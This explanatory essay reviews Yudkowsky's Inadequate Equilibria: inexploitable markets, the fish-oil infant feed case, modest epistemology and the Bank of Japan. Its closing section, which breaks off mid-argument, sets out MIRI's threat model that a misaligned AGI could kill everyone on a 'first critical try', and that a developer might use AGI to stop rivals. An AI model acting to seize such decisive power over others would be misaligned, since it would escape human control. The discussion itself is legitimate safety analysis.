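# Yudkowsky's Inadequate Equilibria and MIRI's view that civilisation will mishandle AGI

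## When does the book say a whole society will miss an obvious improvement?

*Inadequate Equilibria* is a short book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence, about when you should expect to do better than the experts and institutions around you. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and was a senior research fellow there when MIRI published the book on 16 November 2017. The first chapters had been serialised on the forum LessWrong in the preceding weeks, and the whole text is free online. MIRI acknowledged in *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* that the book is not about AI, but ranked it among its most important non-technical publications because it explains the background models MIRI uses to judge whether a project or strategy is promising.

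### Wrong prices that nobody can profit from

The argument starts from financial markets. Economists call a price efficient if you cannot predict its average movement from what you know, though it may still swing. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying put. The expected change is 0.3 × $10 − 0.2 × $15, which is zero, so someone who knows only these odds cannot expect to profit by buying the share or by betting against it. Efficiency depends on what the observer knows, so an insider with unpublished news may be able to predict the same share quite well.

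Houses work differently, which Yudkowsky illustrates with an imaginary town called Boomville. About 10,000 of its houses are for sale. 20,000 optimists think prices can only go up, while 10,000 fund managers think the local shale-oil business may collapse and bring prices down. If these were shares, the managers would sell short by borrowing them, selling them, and buying them back after the fall, and their selling would push the price down. Nobody can do that with a stranger's house. So the optimists bid against one another until the price drives half of them out, and the managers can only decline to buy. The price is wrong, but the many people who know it cannot make money from that knowledge.

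Yudkowsky calls a market like this inexploitable, meaning that you cannot knowably gain much more of the resource than your competitors. In Boomville, the barrier only keeps people from correcting prices that are too high. Someone would immediately buy a house that was plainly too cheap, so a town with an overheated housing market should have many overpriced houses and few bargains. This prediction is more specific than the usual complaint that markets are irrational.

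Price gaps that look like free money often persist because obstacles keep people from profiting much from them. At one point in the 2016 American presidential campaign, the betting site PredictIt put Hillary Clinton's chances at 60% while the larger site Betfair had her at 80%. Betting on Clinton at PredictIt and on Donald Trump at Betfair would have cost 80 cents and paid a dollar whichever of them won. But PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals and capped each bet at $850. Yudkowsky reckoned that buying Clinton shares there would earn him about $30 after fees and income tax. Without those obstacles, he argues, other people would have closed the gap before he saw it.

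Inexploitability concerns a single resource, such as money, while inadequacy concerns the rate at which a system turns one thing into another, such as dollars into lives saved or research hours into treatments. A system is inadequate at a given rate if its members could reach that rate and many of them want to, but something about how the system works stops them. A health service that fails to take a well-known measure that would save 10,000 lives for $100,000 is inadequate at that rate, even if all its doctors and managers are working as hard as they can.

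The book calls a gain that a competitor inside the system could still pick up "free energy", and much of its argument depends on the claim that a badly failing system usually has none. A newcomer sees that an institution meant to cook omelettes cooks terrible ones, and concludes that a better cook could take it over. Yudkowsky calls this the Free Energy Fallacy. The people inside are already competing hard for money, posts and prestige, and cooking better omelettes does little to help them get these. Even Bill Gates's fortune has no free energy in this sense, because many applicants already compete for every dollar and every minute he gives away.

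### One altruist, two broken parts

The book uses a toy model of academic research to show how such a state can last. In the model, a project goes ahead only if a researcher and a grantmaker both want it. Researchers want citations, and as a group they are virtually certain to seize any clear chance to earn at least 2 per workday, such as 40 days of work that would visibly bring in 80 citations. The average paper may earn far less than this.

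Suppose first that grantmakers are altruistic and will fund any project that buys a year of healthy life for $100 or less. A project that yields 1,000 healthy years per dollar might still go undone, because it would earn researchers too few citations. But it takes only one researcher who cares more about health than citations to fix this, since the grantmakers will fund the work. A second such researcher will take the next best project, at perhaps 500 years per dollar, and the field will improve step by step.

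The book then supposes that grantmakers want prestige, which it measures in "microHawkings", millionths of the glory of an association with the physicist Stephen Hawking. It also supposes that some grantmaker will always fund a project that offers 20 microHawkings per dollar, so one Hawking costs $50,000. Any project that offers both 2 citations per workday and 20 microHawkings per dollar goes ahead. A project that meets neither threshold does not, even if it would give 100 healthy years per dollar, because an altruistic researcher who takes it up finds nobody to pay for it, and an altruistic grantmaker finds nobody qualified to do it.

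That last step assumes that academia is bad at matching researchers with funders, a point the book makes only in passing. If the two altruists could easily find each other, the second failure would be nearly as fragile as the first. The model also allows someone rich enough to pay for everything to fix the system, so Yudkowsky concludes only that individuals who are not billionaires usually cannot repair grossly inadequate systems.

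### Three causes of failure

The third chapter, "Moloch's Toolbox", sorts the ways real systems get stuck. Most of it is a dialogue in which a visitor from a better-run planet asks why American hospitals are letting babies die. A student called Simplicio blames fools and villains, while an economist called Cecie explains the deaths in terms of incentives.

The babies cannot digest food, often because they have too little working bowel, so doctors drip nutrients into a vein. For decades the fat in the American mixture came from soybean oil, and many babies developed liver disease. Omegaven, a fish-oil emulsion already on sale in Europe, seemed to reverse it. The book quotes a comparison in which 3 of 42 babies on fish oil died and 1 needed a liver transplant, while 12 of 49 babies on soybean oil died and 6 needed transplants. In 2016 an American doctor still needed special permission from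 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, to use Omegaven.

Cecie begins with decision-makers who do not benefit from the improvement. A large trial might have settled the matter, but journals and universities reward discoveries far more than confirmations, so the scientists running it and their funders would have gained little. A doctor who used the unapproved feed without permission would lose their job even if the baby did well.

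A society can also miss an improvement when the people who know about it cannot credibly tell others. Sellers of good and bad used cars all say their cars are sound, so a buyer learns almost nothing from the claim. An expert who knows that a hospital feed is harming babies has the same problem as the honest seller. The public hears many urgent appeals and cannot tell which ones deserve attention, and a story about competing fatty acids, with no villain, provokes less outrage than other appeals do.

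Cecie puts most weight on bad Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. It is bad if everybody would gain by moving together to another stable state. For example, universities hire people who publish in prestigious journals because the best researchers publish there, and the best researchers publish there because it helps them get hired. An editor who insisted on replications would lose papers to rival journals, and a scientist who switched alone to better statistical methods would lose the chance of a university job.

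The second half of the chapter, *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)*, discusses why nobody changes the laws, starting with an example from venture capital. In the example, investors believe that successful founders have red hair. An early investor who thinks this is nonsense will still turn away a blond founder, because the company will fail if later investors refuse to fund it. The same thing happens even if no investor holds the belief, as long as each thinks the others do. Voters face a similar problem when the candidate with the most votes wins. Someone who prefers a third candidate votes for the less bad of the two front-runners, because any other vote is wasted. Politicians avoid subjects that journalists would report as a blunder, so the rules for approving drugs stay as they are.

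Each step in this explanation is plausible, but the explanation as a whole is hard to test. The three causes are so broad that an economist as fluent as Cecie could use them to explain almost any failure after the event. Yudkowsky himself warns that a person with only slightly too little self-doubt can argue that any institution is inadequate. The book's argument therefore depends heavily on whether the facts of its central case are right.

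### How Omegaven reached American hospitals

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander re-examined the case in *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story* in 2021, after a reader challenged his shorter account. His main source was a speech by Kathleen Gura, the pharmacist at Boston Children's Hospital who did most to win approval for Omegaven. In 2002 Gura needed a feed for a child with a soy allergy. She learned of Omegaven from a nutritionist with European contacts, and within 48 hours she had the FDA's permission to import it. She gave the leftovers to Mark Puder, a researcher who was using laboratory animals to look for the cause of the liver disease, and the animals on fish oil did not develop it. In 2004 the team tried it on a newborn who had no other options, and the child recovered.

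Support came slowly. The team wrote almost 20 grant proposals and kept hearing that everyone knew the lipids were not to blame. Journals showed little interest in the case reports. Fresenius, the manufacturer, saw no business in a cheap product for a rare disease, and applied for American approval only in 2012, after Gura's team had campaigned against the company in the press. The Houston hospital Texas Children's (2018) reported that the FDA approved the product on 27 July 2018, eight months after the book came out.

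The blogger Kevin Drum read the same speech and thought it refuted Alexander. In Gura's account, the FDA helped by granting the emergency exemptions, suggesting a regular research permit, catching a flaw in the application that would have limited the product's use, and accepting comparisons with past patients in place of a randomised trial. The application also took six years, not sixteen. Alexander replied that the officials had done their job well but that the job itself was the problem. He argued that when the law forbids every treatment until somebody has paid for years of studies, a firm with a good but unprofitable product has no reason to begin. He conceded that he had exaggerated the delay and lowered his estimate from twenty years to between five and ten.

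Drum seems right about how the agency behaved, and Alexander about why Fresenius held back. The book's argument doesn't depend on anyone at the FDA acting badly. Yudkowsky argues that several parts of a system fail at once, and Gura's account, in which funders, journals and the manufacturer were all indifferent, fits that better than the simpler story of a regulator blocking a cure. Her account also fits the toy model, because the research survived only when departments of Gura's own hospital paid for it after outside funders would not, so the willing researchers and funder were already in the same institution.

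The book is less accurate on other details. It states that in 2012 only Boston Children's could provide a properly formulated feed. But by 2018 Texas Children's had been giving Omegaven to newborns for over a decade under compassionate-use rules, and Texas Medical Center's *New drug helps reverse liver damage in preemies* (2018) put the number of babies treated there at nearly 300. The FDA had standard forms for doctors who wanted Omegaven for one patient or several.

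*Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)* makes a more serious mistake at the end of the dialogue. It argues that because babies were still receiving soybean oil, nobody on Earth was both able to start a project against it and convinced that this was the most important thing to do with their life. Gura and her colleagues had been working on exactly this problem for more than a decade. One could reply that they were not choosing among all the world's problems, as the book's ideal altruist would. Still, the book infers from the bad outcome that nobody was seriously trying to fix it, when Gura and her colleagues were.

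### What the medical evidence supports

The Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of clinical trials, offer only weak support for fish oil. Kapoor, Malviya and Soll (2019), in *Lipid emulsions for parenterally fed term and late preterm infants*, found only two randomised trials in babies who already had the liver disease, with 40 infants in total. Only the smaller trial, with 16 infants, tested Omegaven itself. Feeds containing fish oil roughly halved the risk of cholestasis, or obstructed bile flow (risk ratio 0.54, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.91). There was no evidence of a difference in deaths. The reviewers rated all this evidence as very low-quality. Their companion review, *Lipid emulsions for parenterally fed preterm infants* (2019), covered 29 trials and 2,037 infants and found no fat better than another for preventing the disease.

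Alexander mentions a small randomised trial in which Omegaven cut deaths to a quarter, but neither review's summary reports such a result. He may have had in mind the comparison quoted in the book, where the rate of death or transplant was 9% on fish oil and 37% on soybean oil. That is a fourfold gap, but the study was probably not randomised. *Pathogenesis and Management of Intestinal Failure-Associated Liver Disease* (Abi-Aad, Lovell and colleagues, 2025) describes what looks like the same research, with 49 historical controls, meaning earlier patients who had stayed on soybean oil. Such a comparison makes a new treatment look more effective than it is if the rest of the care has improved in the meantime.

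FDA staff wrote in AAP News' *FDA OKs first injectable fish oil triglyceride emulsion for parenteral nutrition* (2018) that the studies were too small and too loosely designed to show that Omegaven was better than soybean oil, or even no worse. The agency approved it as a source of calories and fatty acids for children who already have the condition, not to prevent it.

Specialists have nonetheless come to rely on fish oil. Abi-Aad and colleagues cite a study in which cholestasis cleared in 75% of infants after three to six months on fish oil, compared with 6% of those who continued on soybean oil, though they do not recommend fish oil alone for patients without the liver disease. In *Neonatal growth with fish oil or mixed oil lipid emulsions*, Gutzwiller and Huff (2026) retrospectively compared 24 newborns on Omegaven with 22 on a newer blend of four oils. Bilirubin, the pigment that builds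 up when bile stops flowing, fell in the Omegaven group and rose in the other. One infant died in the Omegaven group and two in the other, too few deaths to show a difference between the groups. Omegaven was still the only fat emulsion with FDA approval for this disease in children.

The book favoured the right product in 2017, but its explanation of why the product works is less well supported and may be wrong. Yudkowsky blames soybean oil for supplying too much omega-6 fat and too little usable omega-3. According to the American label, which UCSF reproduces, nobody has shown that the ratio between the two explains the results. Abi-Aad and colleagues think the ratio contributes, but they give a key role to plant sterols, which are plentiful in soybean oil and almost absent from fish oil. Mice on the fish-oil feed stayed well until researchers added a plant sterol to it.

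There is fairly good evidence that Omegaven reverses the liver disease, but weaker evidence that it saves lives. Alexander's estimate that hundreds to thousands of babies died because they didn't get it depends on the weaker evidence.

Yudkowsky's earlier stock example was infection from central lines, the tubes that hospitals run into large veins. These infections killed 60,000 American patients a year, and a five-item checklist could prevent at least half of them. He stopped using the example after learning in 2015 that hospitals were adopting such precautions and that infections had fallen by 43%, probably in part because a new law had tied hospitals' federal payments to the problem. Both of his leading medical cases have therefore improved, this one with the help of a change in incentives and the other after some fourteen years of effort by a few insiders. Two cases are not many, but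 they suggest that such systems can improve, though slowly.

### The obstinate official

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, loved the book and thought the dialogue was its best part. He doubted, however, that most failures need such elaborate explanations, and in effect partly agreed with Simplicio, the character the dialogue mocks. In about two thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracy, he wrote, the cause was an "empty skull", a single person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. He did not believe that he or his friends would have been as obstinate in the same position.

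Some of Aaronson's readers argued that the book's theory does cover unhelpful officials. One said that an official who gains nothing by helping will find it easiest to do nothing, which would make this an ordinary case of a decision-maker who does not benefit. But the helpful official at the next desk has the same salary and the same rules, so incentives cannot explain why one helps and the other does not, and that difference was Aaronson's point. Another reader, Douglas Knight, gave a better answer. He said the book is mainly about systems that produce knowledge, such as science and medicine, and much less about offices that process requests. He added that the biggest obstacle to Omegaven was probably the manufacturer's decision not to seek American approval.

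Aaronson's two-thirds figure comes from his memory of his own disputes, so we can't use it to estimate what share of a country's large failures individuals cause. But it does expose a gap in the method, because a bad result looks the same from outside whether an equilibrium or a stubborn person produced it, and the remedies are quite different. A lone outsider can solve a problem caused by one person by appealing to that person's superior. Replacing the person won't help if the cause is an equilibrium, because the successor will behave in the same way.

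Gura met both kinds of obstacle. Her hospital's ethics board would not let her obtain patients' consent for her own study until a vice-president of the hospital took her side. She also sent grant proposals to a variety of funders, and by her account they all rejected them. Such agreement among people who decide separately is much better evidence of a systemic failure than the bad outcome alone, although they could also have shared an honest mistake about lipids.

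## Should an outsider ever trust their own judgement over the experts'?

Even if institutions often fail for the reasons the book gives, an outsider may be unable to tell when they have failed. Some people who distrust their doctors are right about infant feeds and many others are wrong about vaccines, but both groups feel equally sure. Later in the book, Yudkowsky attacks a common response to this problem, which he calls modest epistemology. It holds that you should give your own reasoning little weight against the opinion of experts or the majority. People who accept it favour the outside view, which judges a case by how similar cases usually turn out, over the inside view, which judges it by its own details.

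### The case for deference

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the book's first chapter, Yudkowsky quotes the software developer Hal Finney, who endorsed "abandoning personal judgment on most matters in favor of the majority view". Finney noted that the average person would be right more often if they adopted the most popular position on as many issues as they could. He allowed exceptions for good and convincing reasons, but finding your own opinion sound was not enough.

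A theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976 gives deference some mathematical support. It concerns ideal reasoners who start with the same probabilities and revise them correctly as evidence comes in. If two of them know each other's current estimate, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end, then the two estimates must be equal. If we started with the same probabilities and your estimate now differs from mine, you must have seen something I haven't, so I should revise my estimate. You can then infer something about my evidence from my new estimate, so you should revise yours too.

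Agreement of this kind need not mean averaging the two starting estimates. Gregory Lewis, who works on catastrophic biological risks, repeats an example of Finney's in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). Two coins land out of sight. You learn that the first is heads, I learn that the second is heads, and each of us puts the chance of two heads at one half. Either of us would have said zero if our coin had been tails, so after hearing each other's estimates we both know that both coins are heads.

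The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extended Aumann's result to less ideal reasoners. If two people with the same starting probabilities keep disagreeing, at least one has made a mistake, but the mathematics doesn't show which one.

Lewis's own argument doesn't need ideal reasoners. Adam and Beatrice are epistemic peers, about equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. After a long discussion, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver, an outsider who knows only this, should say 60%, and over 10,000 such trees he will do better by splitting the difference than by favouring either of them. Adam knows everything Oliver knows about how reliable the two of them are, so Lewis thinks he should say 60% as well. Adam's reasons for seeing an oak already went into his 80%, so he would be counting them twice if he used them to move the average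 back towards his own view.

The advantage grows with the number of people. If their errors are independent and centre on the truth, the average of 10 guesses is typically about 3 times as accurate as a single guess, and the average of 100 is 10 times as accurate. Averaging doesn't shrink an error that everybody shares, so the book's argument about institutions could still hold. Where experts know far more than you, Lewis compares your brain to a sundial and theirs to an atomic clock, because your judgement adds nothing once you know theirs.

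If everybody deferred, nobody would discover anything. Lewis therefore separates your own impression of a question from your all-things-considered belief, which also takes account of what others think. You should investigate and argue from the impression but act on the belief. Reporting the impression in public also helps. Suppose Adam's impression is 80%, while Beatrice and a third person both have impressions of 40%. If Beatrice announces 60% after averaging with Adam, the third person will compute an average of 60% instead of 53%, because Adam's view has been counted one and a half times.

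Lewis gives the economist Scott Sumner as a model of this attitude. Sumner argues for an unorthodox theory of money but wrote that, if we were dictators, "we should implement the consensus view of optimal policy, not our own". He is also the blogger Yudkowsky trusted over the Bank of Japan.

### Rule M

Yudkowsky had seen no formal statement of modesty from its supporters, so he wrote one and called it Rule M. It applies to broad classes of beliefs, such as "I have a better than average way of forming opinions". People who hold such beliefs are wrong at some average rate, and most of them think they are exceptions. Under Rule M, you must assume that you are wrong at the same rate. You can't adjust for anything that sets you apart, such as training in statistics, because the others could all point to something too.

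Probability theory requires you to use all your evidence, and Rule M has you ignore most of it. If people are dreaming a third of the time when they believe they are awake, then under Rule M you should assign a 33% chance to being asleep now. Yudkowsky replies that waking experience differs from dreams in ways you can notice, and that a dreamer's failure to notice them is no reason for you to ignore them. He also imagines the first AI system far more intelligent than any human. Many patients in psychiatric hospitals have believed they were that intelligent, and all of them were wrong, so under Rule M the AI should conclude that it is a psychiatric patient.

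His other attempt to reduce modesty to absurdity came from a conversation with an acquaintance, who had suggested treating every brain as a randomly assigned receiver of unknown quality, so that nobody may assume theirs is better than average. Yudkowsky asked why the man did not believe in God, since most people do. "Just no," he answered. But anyone who may say that about God trusts their own reasoning over the majority's at some point, and Yudkowsky asked why he himself could not say the same about a disputed question in physics. Deferring only to scientists does not solve the problem, because a believer can equally defer only to priests.

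These arguments defeat the receiver theory, and they defeat Finney's rule without his exceptions. They mostly don't apply to Lewis's version, which lets you use detailed evidence about who is reliable. A superintelligence following it could conclude from its own performance that it has no peers. Lewis himself puts the probability that God exists at about 10%. He discounts the majority because people do not form their religious beliefs independently, and he discounts philosophers of religion, most of whom believe, because believers are more likely to enter the field.

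Such discounting still requires private judgement, though. Lewis admits that working out which experts count, and how independent they are, begins to look like the inside view. *How modest should you be*, a later essay in the same debate, argued that the reasons bearing on a question should sometimes affect your view, even if only by affecting whom you treat as a peer. Lewis also says that only a minority of philosophers accept views like his, so a consistently modest person should give them up. His answer, which he calls inelegant, is to be modest about everything except modesty, which is hard to distinguish from "just no".

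Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on how to ignore sunk costs, while his colleague Anna Salamon urged him to improvise one and see what happened. The lesson failed. He now hesitates to disagree with Salamon once she has heard his reasons. He points out that any rule based on reputation would have favoured him, since he was then the better-known teacher of such skills. So he and Lewis both think that people's opinions should be weighted by evidence of their reliability. Until such evidence comes in, Lewis would defer, while Yudkowsky would think about the question itself.

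### The time-share and the stock-picker

Yudkowsky wrote that he would take modesty seriously if he saw its advocates "accomplishing great deeds through the strength of their diffidence". In *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander argued that this was the wrong test, because modesty exists to prevent serious mistakes, and people don't become famous for avoiding those. His father used to attend sales presentations for time-shares (part-ownership of holiday homes) and came out convinced every time. His family would remind him that everybody who bought one regretted it, and he would decide not to buy, even though he still found the pitch persuasive.

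Alexander also compared the book to an investment guide that recommends buying lots of stocks because Warren Buffett did so and became rich. The advice would be safe if the guide were delivered only to Buffett. Yudkowsky does say that he expects his readers to be much better reasoners than the average person, and jokes that he will withdraw the claim if more than 30% of the world's population reads the book. Alexander thought this assumption was probably true, but it still bothered him, because people who wrongly believed themselves good judges would reason the same way. Some of his friends, for example, agree that most people get a skewed view of politics from biased media, but insist that their own favourite site uses real statistics.

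Yudkowsky replies that no rule of reasoning can stop a crackpot from misusing it, just as programmers say that no language will ever make it difficult to write bad code. A method can be sound even if fools claim to follow it. That seems right in theory, but the book also gives practical advice, and a reader who wants to follow it needs to know whether they would misuse it. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2017) accordingly asked people who claim to see what institutions miss for decent evidence that they are above average.

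### Choosing between experts

Yudkowsky thinks his readers may substantially improve on what civilisation knows at most twice in a lifetime, after years of work. About once a year, they may combine existing unorthodox ideas into something that works better for them personally than the standard advice. Picking the right side in an existing dispute between experts is much easier, and he thinks people can do it often if they can follow the arguments and there are strong signs of who is more trustworthy.

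Robin Hanson focused on this last claim in his review, *Why Be Contrarian?* (Overcoming Bias, 2017). He called the work "really two separate books". The longer one explains well why individuals can beat official advice when they act for themselves. For example, officials may put up road signs to keep traffic away from residents who complain, but a driver with a GPS can ignore the signs. However, the existence of bad institutions does not show that a reader can tell which of two disagreeing experts is right. Hanson argued that this requires being better than those experts, not just better than the general public, at judging whose reasoning to trust.

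Yudkowsky thinks he has signs that he can choose well between experts, such as knowing the rules of probability and having practised techniques against bias. In an accompanying essay he noted that, for any given bias, about 10% of undergraduates don't show it in the laboratory, so it should be possible to match them with effort. Hanson replied that the book offers no evidence that people with such training choose better between experts, or that their advantage is large enough to justify the disagreements Yudkowsky permits. The laboratory results don't supply that evidence, since a person can avoid a standard bias and still misjudge a dispute about monetary policy. Yudkowsky concedes that many people who search for better experts end up with faith healers.

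Lewis doubts that amateurs can add much even to disputes they have studied. An introductory economics course seems to prove that minimum wages destroy jobs, yet 38 American economists polled on the question were fairly evenly divided. They all know the introductory argument, so they presumably know more than that. When experts are split, Lewis would have low confidence in either side, and a few months of reading should barely change that.

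### Lewis's test

Lewis accepts that bad incentives can ruin a field. But immodesty helps only if such failures are common and outsiders can both identify them reliably and do better than the failed experts. Doing better is hard. Drug companies bias their trials, but good results are still easier to get with a drug that works, so their findings remain better than guesses. An outsider who believes the experts overlooked some evidence can check by showing it to them. If few change their minds, the evidence was probably weaker than it looked.

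The book's own method of identifying failures depends on the ability that Hanson questioned. In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky writes that in practice people notice that American health care is broken by reading economists who blog about it, and seldom need to analyse its incentives from scratch. People who do this must still choose which bloggers to believe.

The track record therefore matters. Lewis's impression, for which he gives no figures, is that the best-known successful contrarians resemble venture capitalists: they are right more often than chance would suggest, but still wrong more often than not. In scored forecasting tournaments like those the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied, careful averages of many people's forecasts beat almost every individual, which favours modesty. But some forecasters beat the typical participant year after year, so people can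 learn from their scores that they have better judgement than most. Inadequate Equilibria contains no such scores for Yudkowsky, and Lewis found both of its showcase examples weak.

### The Bank of Japan

Before 2013 Yudkowsky believed that Japan's central bank was creating too little money and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars in growth. A friend asked how he could know, given Japan's ageing population, heavy regulation and low female employment. Yudkowsky answered that he had found economics bloggers, including Sumner, whose predictions had come true before and whose logic he could follow. The bank's incentives also gave little reason to expect competence. Its governors would earn no bonus for adding a trillion dollars to the economy, and investors who saw the mistake had already priced it in, so nobody could profit by correcting it.

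Less than a month after the exchange, the bank got a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and set out to double the money supply under pressure from Prime Minister Shinzo Abe. *Inadequacy and Modesty* reports the result as 2.3% growth in real (inflation-adjusted) gross domestic product, "where the previous trend was for falling RGDP".

Matthew Barnett checked Yudkowsky's account of the Bank of Japan against official data in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023). Real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and he saw no significant change in the trend after Kuroda arrived, or any clear effect on unemployment. The bank did not meet its 2% inflation target for any sustained period until 2022. Prices did jump in April 2014, almost certainly because of a rise in sales tax. Barnett objected to the book treating the episode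 as proof, though he did not think the bank had been wrong to print money.

One reader replied that Yudkowsky should have marked his prediction as untested instead of true, because Sumner's remedy was supposed to work by raising inflation, and inflation hardly rose. Another argued that the bank had not done enough. Barnett answered that even a half-measure should have had a large, visible effect if the old policy was costing trillions. Real growth from 2013 to 2017 was about 1% a year.

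The economist Makoto Saito gives reasons to accept part of the original diagnosis. In *Public Bonds as Money Substitutes at Near-Zero Interest Rates* (2020), he shows that Japan often suffered from weak demand after 1993, severely in 1994, 1999, 2002 and 2009. But he also shows that prices responded little to the remedy. The Bank of Japan's holdings of long-term government bonds rose from 40 trillion yen in early 1999 to 476 trillion in early 2019, while consumer prices stayed almost flat apart from tax rises. Saito argues that this happened because people and banks are content to hold the extra money when interest rates are close to zero. He acknowledges that his model lies outside mainstream economics. In his data, unemployment peaked at 5.5% in July 2009 and began falling well before Kuroda became the bank's governor.

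Other researchers find that the easing helped. *Macroeconomic Effects and Spillovers from Bank of Japan Unconventional Monetary Policy* (Carrière-Swallow, Kindberg-Hanlon and Smirnov, 2025) used asset price movements to measure the surprise in each policy announcement, and found that unexpected bond-buying raised economic activity and lowered unemployment. The size of the benefit is much less certain. *Survey of the Effects of Unconventional Monetary Policy* (Aoki and Ueda, 2025) reports that estimates for purchases equivalent to a 10% increase in bank reserves range from no detectable effect on output to a gain of about 3%.

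The Bank of Japan estimated in its review that its large-scale easing had raised GDP by 1.3% to 1.8%, according to investingLive's *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (2024). If that refers to the level of annual output, the gain was roughly 7 to 10 trillion yen a year, or less than $100 billion at the exchange rates of the late 2010s. At that rate, it would take more than a decade to total one trillion dollars. The bank was also judging its own policy, and economists quoted in Arab News Japan's *Economists see BOJ's policy review as insufficient* (2024) thought it had not adequately analysed the side effects.

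Yudkowsky probably picked the better side, but the growth figures do not support him in the way he describes, and the claim about trillions remains unproven. The case is also weak evidence against modesty. As he points out, Nobel laureates had criticised the bank, and so had Ben Bernanke, later head of the American central bank. Someone could therefore have reached Yudkowsky's conclusion by deferring to eminent economists rather than to the bank's governors, who held the opposite view. Lewis's rule is clear only once you have decided which of these groups are the experts.

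### The 130 light bulbs

Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. By 2014 she had tried sitting in front of a small lightbox for an hour a day. This did not help, but a trip to sunny Chile did. Yudkowsky reasoned that she needed more light and, though he found no published study of the idea, hung 65 LED bulbs in the living room and 65 in her bedroom, each as bright as an ordinary 60-watt bulb, for about $600. Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the winter of 2015. They partly returned the next winter, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights, but she still suffered much less than before.

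One would expect that pattern if the light was working. But depression varies from year to year, and both of them knew about the treatment and hoped it would succeed. Only a controlled comparison with an ordinary lightbox could show how much the extra bulbs contributed. Yudkowsky writes in a note that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably. He predicts only that it would work often enough to be worth trying in severe cases that resist other treatment.

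One patient is very weak evidence that an amateur can out-think medicine. Trying the bulbs was still a good decision, and it did not require much confidence. At $600 a try, even a one-in-ten chance of success works out at $6,000 per success, which is not much to pay for relief from a crippling illness. Lewis could have bought the bulbs too, since he allows that people are often the best judges of what works for them and objects only when they generalise from their own case to everybody else's. The couple could also find out within one winter whether they were wrong, with little harm to anyone, whereas a critic of a central bank has to persuade the bank to run the experiment on a whole country.

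## Why does MIRI expect governments and AI companies to mishandle AGI?

The light bulbs were a cheap experiment, and a central bank that prints too little money can change course later. MIRI expects no second chance with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Part of its case is that alignment, making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, is very difficult. The rest is civilisational inadequacy, the thesis that major institutions often fail at important tasks even when the remedy is known.

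The conclusion depends on both claims. If alignment were easy, even careless companies would probably manage it, much as carmakers manage to fit working brakes. If it were hard but everyone in charge understood this and could cooperate, they would wait to build AGI until they knew how to align it.

### No second try

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, thinks people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that a textbook from a century in the future might let them do it in six months. He also sets a low standard for success, since he would accept an AGI that carries out one decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

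Yudkowsky stresses that developers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone. At some point they must rely on those methods in a system strong enough to do so. If the methods fail then, nobody survives to correct them, so the methods have to work on what he calls the "first critical try".

Yudkowsky thinks developers can't simply wait, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful actors hold back, they only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. He therefore thought the first careful developer would have to use its AGI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

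To handle AGI well, an institution would have to act on a danger nobody has yet experienced, hold back while rivals advance, and be right the first time. Few institutions have had to do all three at once. But the task is this hard only if the first serious failure is fatal. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead expected developers to face slightly easier control problems first, with slightly less at stake, and to learn from them.

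### What an adequate project would need

MIRI doubted the people in charge long before there were large AI companies. In *Elites and AI* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, asked whether the world's elites would handle the creation of AI well, and answered "probably not". He was collecting opinions and did not present them as strong evidence. MIRI's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* (2014) opens with a political scientist's prediction that nations will not make the "heroic" effort needed to limit global warming to two degrees.

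A more exact standard appears in Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), which he drafted in 2017. The six dimensions are:

- Trustworthy command: the people with final authority can be trusted with so powerful a system.
- Research closure: the project keeps its discoveries to itself, so that less careful groups cannot use them.
- Strong operational security: spies and thieves cannot take the work.
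- Commitment to the common good: the project means to use AGI for everyone's benefit.
- Alignment mindset: the developers treat a design as unsafe until they can state and check every assumption that its safety depends on.
- Requisite resources: the project has enough money, staff and computing power to compete.

MIRI added that such a project would need a large enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety. In 2017 it believed that no existing project met all the conditions, though it saw ways that one could.

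Some of the conditions are hard to combine. Outsiders will struggle to check whether a secretive project's leaders deserve trust, and a company that raises billions from investors will find it harder to put the common good first. "Adequate" is used here to mean good enough for the job, not in the technical sense it has in *Inadequate Equilibria*.

The book's analysis is easier to recognise in *AGI Ruin*'s description of AI safety researchers. Yudkowsky writes that almost all of them choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper, and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. The researchers he describes behave like the citation-seekers in the book's toy model, although he does not cite it. In the book's *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he asks whether the lack of academic work on alignment before 2015 was a sign that no useful work was possible. The book's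 account of academic incentives explains that neglect, but it doesn't by itself show that a company or a government will mishandle the finished technology.

### A race between two companies

Competition could lead governments to mishandle AGI. Muehlhauser quotes the economist James Miller, who imagined the American and Chinese militaries each choosing whether to develop superhuman AI slowly or quickly. Each would prefer both going slowly to both going quickly, but each does better by going quickly, whatever the other does.

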